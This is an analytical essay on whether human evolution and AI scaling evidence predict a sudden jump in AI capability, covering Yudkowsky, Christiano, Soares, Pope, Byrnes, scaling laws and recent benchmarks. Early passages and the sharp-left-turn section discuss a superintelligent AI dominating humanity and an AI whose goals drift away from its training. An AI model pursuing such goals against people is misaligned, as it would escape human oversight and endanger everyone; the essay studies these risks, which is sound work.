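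In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligent" for an AI that no person or group can compete with in any practically important domain. By this definition, a superintelligent AI could dominate us if it tried, so the open question is whether developers can build one.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that humans dominate the planet but doubts that this proves much about the value of general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long. He also argues that intelligence creates dangers, such as technologies that humans could use to destroy themselves. These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence helps a species last, but they offer little reassurance about AI, because a machine that held power for only a century could do permanent harm.

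An AI able to dominate humans would not necessarily want to. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists two separate premises, that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity and that it would want something that destroys us as a side effect. The second does not require hatred, since humans have destroyed much of the chimpanzees' forest mainly because they wanted timber and farmland. But humans evolved to need food and territory, and we can't infer from the comparison with chimpanzees what a machine would want.

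## What the pace of human evolution says about the pace of AI progress

The human line went from ape-like brains to spaceflight within a few million years. Some AI forecasters infer that AI will go through a similar *discontinuity*, a jump in capability far larger than the preceding trend would predict. Whether human evolution supports this inference depends on what changed in the human line and whether the same causes operate when developers build AI.

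### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks what would happen if an AI used its intelligence to improve itself. The answer depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, and he looks to human evolution for evidence.

Suppose a mind's intelligence is proportional to the total work that has gone into improving it. Natural selection does this work at a fairly steady rate, however intelligent the animals become, so their intelligence grows steadily. A self-improving AI does the work itself and works faster as it becomes more intelligent, so its intelligence grows exponentially.

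If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of *W*, self-improvement soon becomes very slow. At *W* = 1,000, intelligence is about 6.9. Gaining one more point takes another 1,718 units of work, and an AI that does about seven units per step needs more than 200 steps. The point after that takes more than 500 steps.

Yudkowsky thinks the fossil record is evidence against such steeply diminishing returns. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. The later step did not take evolution ten times as long or require a hundredfold increase in brain size. He admits the comparison is very oversimplified. Species names mark points in the fossil record, and nobody can show the two intervals brought equal gains in intelligence.

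### A long path does not prove redesign

Yudkowsky thinks most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning they lie in how the brain processes information. This is a version of the architecture account. He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster, because natural selection can change an organ's size quickly.

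Selection could have enlarged the human brain faster than it did. Brain volume roughly tripled in three million years, or about 120,000 generations of 25 years, which is an average increase of 0.0009% per generation. Among living people, brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10%, so the average moved by about one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation per generation. If selection had moved it by a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation, the tripling would have taken less than 30,000 years, so something must have held brain growth back.

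But brain growth could have taken millions of years even if humans needed only more brain tissue, not better algorithms, because larger brains have drawbacks. The brain uses about 20% of an adult's energy, and in 2014 Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that its needs peak in childhood at about two-thirds of the body's resting energy use. A larger head can make birth more dangerous, and a longer childhood delays reproduction. These drawbacks could have offset the benefits of a larger brain until food became more plentiful or there was more worth learning.

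Yudkowsky doubts that childbirth set a firm limit on head size, since some people have larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. That is a good reply to the claim that heads could not grow any further. But the risks of childbirth can slow growth for a long time without setting a maximum size.

### Returns on larger brains

Yudkowsky also argues that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would bring little further benefit, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy. Hominin brains grew instead. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which cheaper lighting leads people to spend more on light.

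A simple model shows what this argument can establish. Let *s* be the size of the brain, *a* the amount of thinking each gram does, *c* the burden each gram places on the animal, and *B* the value of thinking to the animal. Selection favours the size at which *B* × *f*(*as*) − *cs* is greatest, where *f* describes how the benefit grows with the total amount of thinking. The table shows how the best size changes for three versions of *f*.

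| How the benefit grows | Each gram does four times as much | Each gram costs half as much | Thinking is twice as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square root of total thinking | 4 times as large | 4 times as large | 4 times as large |
| With its logarithm | no change | 2 times as large | 2 times as large |
| Towards a maximum, with the shortfall halving when thinking doubles | half as large | 1.4 times as large | 1.4 times as large |

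The column for better algorithms supports Yudkowsky. If better algorithms alone drove the brain's growth, the benefits of thinking cannot have levelled off quickly. But in all three versions, the brain also grows when its tissue becomes easier to sustain or thinking becomes more valuable. A better diet could have done the first, and accumulated knowledge the second, without any change in algorithms. The fossils therefore show that larger brains became a net advantage, but they don't show what caused the change.

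Yudkowsky himself says the evolutionary record gives almost no quantitative information about how ability rises with brain size. Natural selection responds to the number of surviving offspring, and intelligence may add little to that number. His example is John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who had only one child.

He also suggests that size and algorithms can reinforce each other, because a better algorithm is more useful in a larger brain. Similarly, a million-dollar innovation that makes a company 1% more efficient is a bad investment for a company worth ten million dollars but an excellent one for a company worth a billion. He thinks an AI might therefore start to improve itself rapidly just because someone gave an existing design much more computing power, but he sees little way to estimate how likely this is.

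### How much redesign there was time for

Even on Yudkowsky's view, human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. He attributes the lack of new organs to the time evolution needs to build complex machinery. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring takes about 2 ln(500,000)/0.03, or 875, generations to spread through a population of half a million. A second mutation that depends on the first cannot start to spread until the first is common.

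Five million years is about 200,000 generations, enough for only about 230 such changes to spread one after another. Many independent improvements could have spread at the same time, but humans cannot have evolved a mechanism that needed thousands of successive steps. If changes in architecture explain why humans are more intelligent than apes, they probably modified machinery that apes already had.

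Those changes could still have been extraordinarily lucky, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. To test for luck, Yudkowsky imagines many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Each lock takes ten hours to open on average, or even a hundred. The few who open all five in time will have spent about as long on a ten-hour lock as on a hundred-hour one.

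By the same reasoning, very improbable steps in the history of life should be spread across billions of years, so one is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*.

A step that was easy for evolution isn't necessarily quick for engineers, though Yudkowsky expects engineers to have the advantage. Evolution almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are useless, but a person can imagine the finished design. Yudkowsky would be astonished if developers needed 80 years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*.

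That expectation applies best to AI that develops abilities in roughly the order animals did. But computers beat the world chess champion 15 years before they became good at recognising cats in photographs. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a machine could match *Homo erectus* on many problems without resembling it, in which case we could infer little about the pace of AI progress from the short final step in human evolution.

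### Christiano's selection argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains the apparent jump differently. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in world output.

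*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the evolutionary case for more sudden AI progress. Our ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees, but in a geologically short time their descendants had language, science and control of the planet. Christiano replies that natural selection mainly favoured whatever helped chimpanzees survive and reproduce as chimpanzees, rather than skill at technology, science or accumulating culture. We should not be surprised, then, if simple changes could have made them much better at technology.

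Natural selection also cannot favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. Passing on knowledge may greatly benefit a group, but the individual who passes it on gains little. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning and can reward any progress towards them.

Suppose an animal has two traits, foraging and copying others, and each step of evolution can raise one of them by one point. For the first 100 steps, better copying brings almost no advantage, because there is little worth copying. Then conditions change, and copying becomes more valuable than foraging. A developer who wants good copying improves it at every step, including the first 100.

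| Steps | Foraging under evolution | Copying under evolution | Copying under a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

Under evolution, copying stays at zero for 100 steps and then climbs rapidly, although it never becomes easier to improve. Someone who measured only copying would see a jump in ability, but the only change was in what selection rewarded.

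This also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that chimpanzees should have nearly caught up with us if returns diminished steeply. Chimpanzees would catch up only if selection pushed them in the same direction. Neanderthals, whose way of life was much closer to ours, came close.

### Whether simple changes could have made apes cultural

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change. He described both numbers as very speculative.

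Of three possible reasons why other animals have so little culture, Ngo gives 40% to the possibility that culture is not very useful until an animal has other abilities near the human level. Going from a 90% to a 95% chance of copying a skill correctly doubles the expected length of a chain of copies, so a steady improvement in copying can produce an abrupt improvement in what a group retains, even if a developer is aiming for it. In the two-trait example, the usefulness of copying would rise unevenly even as copying itself improved smoothly.

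One reader objected that skills differ in difficulty. Animals may be able to pass on how to catch fish long before they can pass on how to build houses. The number of skills above the threshold could then grow gradually, even if each one crosses it suddenly. Ngo accepted that his argument was not conclusive, but replied that some skills are prerequisites for others, which makes accurate copying more important.

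Ngo gives the most weight, 45%, to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that early forms of culture would have been useful but were hard for natural selection to favour. This is because a speaker gains nothing without a listener, and listeners need some protection from lies. Yet animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often starting among relatives, so Ngo doubts that these problems were impossible to overcome. He finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

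The remaining 15% is the estimated probability that such skills need complex machinery. Human infants' ability to acquire language looks sophisticated, and parrots can form words but have never developed even a simple language in the wild.

Simple changes, if they exist, can support either side. They would mean that a small change to a mind can greatly increase its power, as Yudkowsky believes, but also that developers who look for such changes may find them early, while AI is still weak, as Christiano expects. Ngo's second question therefore matters more. He thinks researchers may spend long periods looking in the wrong direction while computing power accumulates, then find an important idea and apply it all at once. That would be a reason to expect a jump, but one based on how AI researchers work, not on human evolution.

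### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

Yudkowsky answered in a written conversation with Christiano in 2021. He argued that natural selection had selected humans for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and that the same brains turned out to be capable of metallurgy and nuclear physics, which it had never selected for. If a modest number of genetic changes to an ape added so many abilities at once, he argued, AI developers might come across a similar change. In his view, Christiano had shown only that circumstances differ and then assumed that progress would be smooth.

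He also disputed the idea that a slightly weaker version of a technology must have nearly as much effect as the stronger one. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but much less than 10% of our impact on the environment.

This last comparison mixes individual ability with accumulated achievement. Human impact has grown enormously since farming began, while brains have stayed nearly the same, so the chimpanzees' small impact is not evidence of how abruptly thinking improved.

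We also don't know that only a modest number of genetic changes mattered. Yudkowsky's point about breadth is stronger, because evolution did produce brains that could learn subjects their ancestors never encountered. Christiano's argument explains why this ability might have evolved late, but it doesn't show that the ability must emerge gradually in AI.

### The sharp left turn

Soares named the expected jump the *sharp left turn* in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some team will build an AI whose abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, until it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. It would not need specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering.

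The jump in ability that Soares expects does not require an AI to rewrite itself. He points out that humans easily surpass other animals even though they cannot redesign their own brains. He expects the jump because many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that learns them well in one field could apply them in others. This is a reason to expect abilities to spread between fields, but not to expect them to spread all at once.

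Soares's evidence for suddenness is that humans sharply accelerated progress on measures such as flying speed, altitude and cargo capacity. But people first flew in a balloon in 1783, more than 200,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. The acceleration came from accumulated technology, long after the brain had reached its modern size.

He also predicts that an AI's goals will not survive the turn as well as its abilities do. He compares this to human evolution, where natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people use contraception. Whether that comparison is sound is a separate question from how fast abilities will grow.

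### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans advanced so quickly for a reason that does not apply to AI. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reliably reach the next generation. Culture lets humans also pass on some of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. He calculates that even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

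The calculation assumes that an update in the brain is worth at least as much as a round of natural selection, though nobody can measure this. It also implies that if one millionth of what chimpanzees learn survived, their culture should advance about 1,000 times as fast as their genes. Chimpanzees do pass on some techniques, but their culture shows no sign of advancing that fast. Progress depends on whether a group keeps knowledge long enough to build on it, as well as on how much it passes on. Pope's explanation still fits the timing of human achievements better than a sudden change in the brain does.

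He argues that AI has no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on. Developers already train models on what people have written, and each leading model uses much more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest one, so even perfectly reusing their training would add only that much.

Language models also differ from our early ancestors in having a large body of human culture to learn from at the start. Early hominins had little to learn from one another until they could already learn well. Any improvement in a model's ability to use existing human writing can show up immediately, though its ability to add to that writing could still arrive suddenly.

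Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, since AI could speed up AI research or gather its own data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly make learning many orders of magnitude faster. Developers could also study both processes in existing systems.

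In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked Pope what would happen if an AI suddenly became as good at AI research as a human researcher. Pope answered that Mowshowitz had misunderstood him. He had objected to using the human jump as evidence for an AI jump, and to still treating evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

### Byrnes's review of the dispute

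Byrnes reviewed this argument in 2025 in *Sharp left turn discourse*. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and prefers to compare training with what a person learns in one lifetime. But he thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. People generate and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Language models have the fast channel for sharing ideas that Pope describes, but that alone does not let them do the rest.

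Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data. An AI can make similar progress in board games, as AlphaGo Zero did, and in formal mathematics, where software can check proofs. No program can check a business strategy or an economic theory as reliably. People make progress in these areas partly by judging whether ideas make sense and fit what they already know.

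This is a good objection to treating experiments as the only limit on how fast an AI could learn, because some scientists learn much more from the same measurements than others. However, as Byrnes partly concedes, fields without clear tests tend to progress slowly even when capable people work in them. Better judgement might speed up these fields, or the lack of evidence might hold back a machine too.

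When he wrote the review, Byrnes thought publicly available models could not yet carry out the whole cycle to any significant degree. For instance, they could notice a mistake within a conversation but could not permanently correct their knowledge as a person does. He expected some future advance to make this possible in every field. He guessed that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years.

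In the comments, Byrnes told a critic that he was writing about the existence and consequences of the turn, not how programmers would bring it about. He later took a stronger position on speed, arguing that once a new kind of AI did anything impressive, it would need very little further research to reach superintelligence. A critic found his specific arguments for this unconvincing.

Human history is little help in deciding between them. Farming may have taken so long to appear partly because people had so little to build on, and an AI trained on human writing would not have that problem.

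## What AI systems show about size, design and learning

AI developers can vary a learning system's size and design separately and measure the effect of each, which nobody can do with apes. How far the results apply to brains depends partly on what model training corresponds to in biology.

### Evolution, a lifetime, or both

A language model starts with random parameters. In *pretraining*, developers adjust them as the model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Byrnes compares pretraining with what a person learns in one lifetime. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares it with evolution, because the model already has a great deal built in before anyone uses it. He called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

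The two comparisons make the same model look very different.

| | If pretraining is evolution | If pretraining is a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| What the model inherits | 140 gigabytes of parameters | 0.0003 gigabytes of program code |
| What a baby inherits | at most 0.775 gigabytes of DNA | at most 0.775 gigabytes of DNA |
| What the model learns from | the text of one conversation | 15 trillion tokens |
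| What a child learns language from | 100 million words by age 13 | 100 million words by age 13 |

The parameters come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, at two bytes each. The code is Karpathy's *nanochat*, which builds a small chatbot from start to finish in about 8,000 lines, or roughly 320 kilobytes. If pretraining is compared to evolution, the model starts with the trained parameters, which hold 180 times as much information as a baby inherits, including facts about chemistry and history that no baby has. If pretraining is compared to a lifetime of learning, the model starts with only the code, which is less than a two-thousandth of what the genome can hold, and then needs over 100,000 times as much language as a child.

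Comparisons of computing power also depend on whether evolution is counted. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations while growing up, and that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3, which is about 40 times the estimate for growing up but less than a quadrillionth of the estimate for evolution. Both estimates could be off by several factors of ten, but they differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

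Children also learn from much more than words, though vision can't be the main reason they need so few words, because children born blind learn to talk too. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the text used for the largest language models of the time. But most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before.

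A model can also learn within a conversation, without changing its parameters. For example, it can use an invented word correctly after seeing two examples. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the conversation to working memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3's parameters hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while the model stores 320 kilobytes for each token of a conversation, 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than understanding, but they suggest why a model can quote a chapter that a user has just given it but may garble one from its training.

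O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts that people learn from far less data but objects that the comparison measures "the wrong loop". If pretraining corresponds to evolution, we should compare a child's learning with a model's learning after pretraining. But pretraining only partly resembles evolution. As Karpathy explains, it produces the model's ability to learn in conversation, as evolution produced our ability to learn, but it also fills the model with knowledge, as a lifetime does.

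### What a scaling law predicts

A *scaling law* is a measured regularity linking a model's error to its size, training data and computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the average error in predicting the next token, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text, because nobody can predict every word. The table starts from Chinchilla, a model the same researchers built, and changes its size by a factor of 3.3, the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain volume.

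| Model | Error due to limited size | Error due to limited text | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 3.3 times the parameters | 0.056 | 0.163 | 1.909 |
| 3.3 times the parameters and the text | 0.056 | 0.117 | 1.862 |
| Unlimited parameters, same text | 0 | 0.163 | 1.853 |
| Unlimited parameters, a child's 130 million tokens | 0 | 2.196 | 3.886 |

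Making the model 3.3 times larger and training it on the same text cuts the error by 1.4%. Even an infinitely large model would need only 4.4 times less text than Chinchilla to do equally well, or about seven times less with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024. If an infinitely large model read a child's lifetime of language once, its uncertainty about each token would equal that of a choice among 49 equally likely options, compared with seven for Chinchilla. These cases lie far outside the range of the experiments, and a model can read the same text more than once. Still, adding parameters to this design would not enable it to learn from anything like as little language as a child does.

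This agrees with a remark by Patel in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a talk transcript from Web Directions. He thinks it is unclear that developers have made much progress in recent years on how much a model learns from a given amount of data.

A model can improve greatly at a particular skill while its average error falls only slightly. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer. A model that gets each digit right half the time gives the whole answer correctly 3% of the time, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time succeeds 59% of the time. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models because answers were scored as entirely right or wrong. When they gave partial credit, most of the sudden improvements became gradual. The information-capacity theory depends on thresholds in what a mind can do, and these may therefore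 come from the structure of the task as well as from the mind.

### How much of the progress came from better design

Researchers measure how much a design has improved by the computing power it saves. If a new design reaches the same error as the old one with a tenth of the computing power, the gain is tenfold. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient by this measure between 2012 and 2023, on top of the large growth in computing power.

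Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They took a small modern Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the computing. Together, the newer parts and the earlier switch from the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, to the Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, which is higher because the improvements overlap.

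Unlike the later improvements, the change from the LSTM to the Transformer became more valuable with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2017 computing budgets gives a gain of about 77 times. At 2023 budgets the gain is 352 times, even for an early Transformer that divided its budget badly between parameters and text. Correcting that division increases the gain by a further factor of 3.7.

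By this estimate, the total gain by 2023 was 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The Transformer accounted for 8.5 of those and the better division for 1.9, leaving about 1.3 for everything else. The estimate is weakest where it extrapolates, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result considerably.

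The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of recent Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Compared with a plain Transformer, the same models show a constant twofold gain, with no annual improvement. The Transformer, an older invention, became more valuable as developers made models larger.

If brains behave at all like this, there may be no answer to how much of the human advantage came from size and how much from design. A change in wiring could have helped an ancestor with a 400 ml brain only a little but a descendant with a 1,300 ml brain a great deal, so natural selection might have favoured it only in the descendant. The change from LSTMs to Transformers also somewhat resembles a difference that Ghirlanda and colleagues proposed between the fading memory traces of other animals and human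 memory for exact order. An LSTM carries forward a summary of fixed size as it reads, while a Transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier token and can compare them directly. But nothing in the brain is known to work like a Transformer, so this is an analogy and not evidence for their theory.

Language models may have improved more from better training text than from better design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Using the newer text was equivalent to using 12 times as much computing, and using the newer designs was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were largely independent. Patel and Han warn that small models like theirs may benefit most from careful selection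 of text. They also note that many design changes help by stopping very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view with a different argument, though he stresses that he has never trained a language model. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Karpathy's nanochat matched it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning methods by 5, more efficient use of the chips by 2.5 and better text by 8. He thinks learning methods have improved less than tenfold since the Transformer. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling all progress that computing power does not explain "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI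 progress* accepts that better data may account for most of this progress, and adds that different assumptions could change some of the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Good training text and the work of selecting it are both products of human culture. An improvement that comes from better text therefore resembles one that comes from better teaching, which requires neither more brain tissue nor a new brain architecture. Explaining the recent history of AI only in terms of size and design leaves out this factor, which corresponds to the cultural account of human intelligence.

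### Whether present designs are enough

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work). The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that expecting AGI by 2027 required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever secondary-school pupil, and expected a similar increase in computing and efficiency to bring a similar improvement. The graphs do show straight lines relating error to computing power, but the comparison with schoolchildren is his own interpretation.

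One objection is that developers may run out of suitable data. Forethought (2026), in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, accepts that present methods need a great deal of data but doubts that shortages would do more than slow progress. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds the industry's behaviour inconsistent with great optimism. Companies were paying to teach models web browsing and spreadsheets one skill at a time. He argues that most of this work would soon be pointless if they were close to a machine that learns as people do.

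Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on *reinforcement learning*, or learning from trial, error and reward, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power always overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people cite the essay in favour of scaling up language models. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, however, he said that such models mostly copy what people have written and have no test of what is true, because they do not act, see what happens and correct themselves. He would start with what all animals share: "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there".

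Patel answered with Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunters, who have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. He also denied that young children learn by imitation, but in experiments three-year-olds copy even the useless steps of a demonstration. Sutton's view explains what animals can do better than it explains what makes humans different. If language and copying are only a small addition to what squirrels have, it is hard to see why chimpanzees, which have everything squirrels have, are so far behind us.

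Karpathy takes a middle position. He thinks the Transformer resembles "some piece of cortical tissue" because it can learn from text, sound or images, much as the ferrets' auditory cortex learned to see. But he sees no equivalent of the hippocampus, which helps store memories, or of the structures behind emotion and instinct. He expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, a 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Jaeho Seol argues that the Transformer resembles the hippocampus, not the cortex, and that the cortex is made up of differently built areas. Karpathy and Seol match the same machine to different parts of the brain, which suggests the likeness is too loose to show what the machine lacks.

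LeCun argues for a different overall structure. He regards language models as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy magazine, September 2026). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system of six modules. The central module predicts the consequences of possible actions, and another has a fixed part that measures discomfort, somewhat like the inborn drives in Byrnes's theory of the brain. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) also describes the limits of language models as "architectural, not parametric", but it is a review and does not test the claim.

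The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks the missing structure is a way to represent rules and variables. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which end in 0. Given 1111, it produced 1110. People who see the same examples usually infer the rule "repeat the input". In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus called for "a hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach, centered around cognitive models". Many recent systems write and run programs, which manipulate variables exactly, so their success could be evidence for large networks or for the hybrid Marcus recommended.

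Byrnes agrees that language models lack something important but expects it to be simple. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover. He cites the human cortex as proof that it exists, describing it as 100 million similar units running one learning method. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. He expects that a machine with such a method could learn from scratch on a single gaming graphics card. Once it did anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of more work might take it to superintelligence.

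His evidence that the brain's method is simple is weaker than his evidence that it exists. He says that the method must be simple enough to fit in the genome, but the genome's 775 megabytes would hold about 19 million lines of code, roughly 2,400 times as many as nanochat has. He adds that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, which suggests that turning an ape's brain into a human one took few changes. It doesn't show that an ape's brain is simple, since that brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

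The sudden jump also assumes that the new method would be efficient when it first works. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that it would probably first work inefficiently, on a huge cluster of computers. The commenter expects that someone would use it at great expense to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The Transformer offers some support to each side. It was a simple idea with a very large effect, as Byrnes would expect, but most of that effect appeared over several years, as developers spent more on computing.

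### Results on unfamiliar problems and long tasks

Some of these doubts quickly became outdated. In October 2025 Karpathy reported that coding models had been little help with nanochat because they kept replacing his unusual design with the standard one. He took this as a sign that they worked poorly on code unlike any written before.

The most direct test of unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Its small interactive games come with no instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored under 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the software the foundation uses to compare all models. The same model scored 99.9% with software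 that included OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view.

A rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months shows that this kind of system can handle new problems. The second score is just as informative for comparisons with brains, because the network was the same in both tests and better management of its working memory removed almost all the remaining errors. People benefit similarly from pencil and paper. The foundation does not claim that the model is generally intelligent, and games with clear goals are easier to score than most of what people do.

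The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about 270 times as long. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The tasks are mostly in software, and a 50% success rate would be too low for a person doing them as a job.

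AI systems did less well on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the agents' research in both cases. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Byrnes's suspicion that judging which ideas are good is harder to automate than carrying them out.

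These mixed results are another reason not to place AI on Bostrom's single line of intelligence. Patel points out that every mammal keeps learning throughout its life, which the language models of 2025 did not, while those models solved olympiad mathematics that few people could attempt. Sutton called this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like one-year-olds. One plausible reason is that mathematics, unlike balance and touch, has a written record and answers that a program can check. Animals have also had hundreds of millions of years to evolve balance and touch.

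### From machines back to brains

If a machine can do something without a certain mechanism, the mechanism is not strictly necessary, but humans may still have it. Similarly, the success of scaling shows that scaling can produce an ability, not that evolution produced it the same way. In computer vision, systems with different amounts of built-in structure have reached similar abilities. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring points in an image belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer has much less built in. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, and better after training on 300 million. No one could tell from the final scores alone which system had started with more structure.

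The experiment also suggests why evolution might have favored more inherited structure. Such structure helps most when experience is scarce, and a young animal can't wait for 300 million examples. Human children have much longer to learn, but something must still explain why they need so few words to learn language. It could be a better general learning rule, inborn drives that direct attention, or knowledge about the world.

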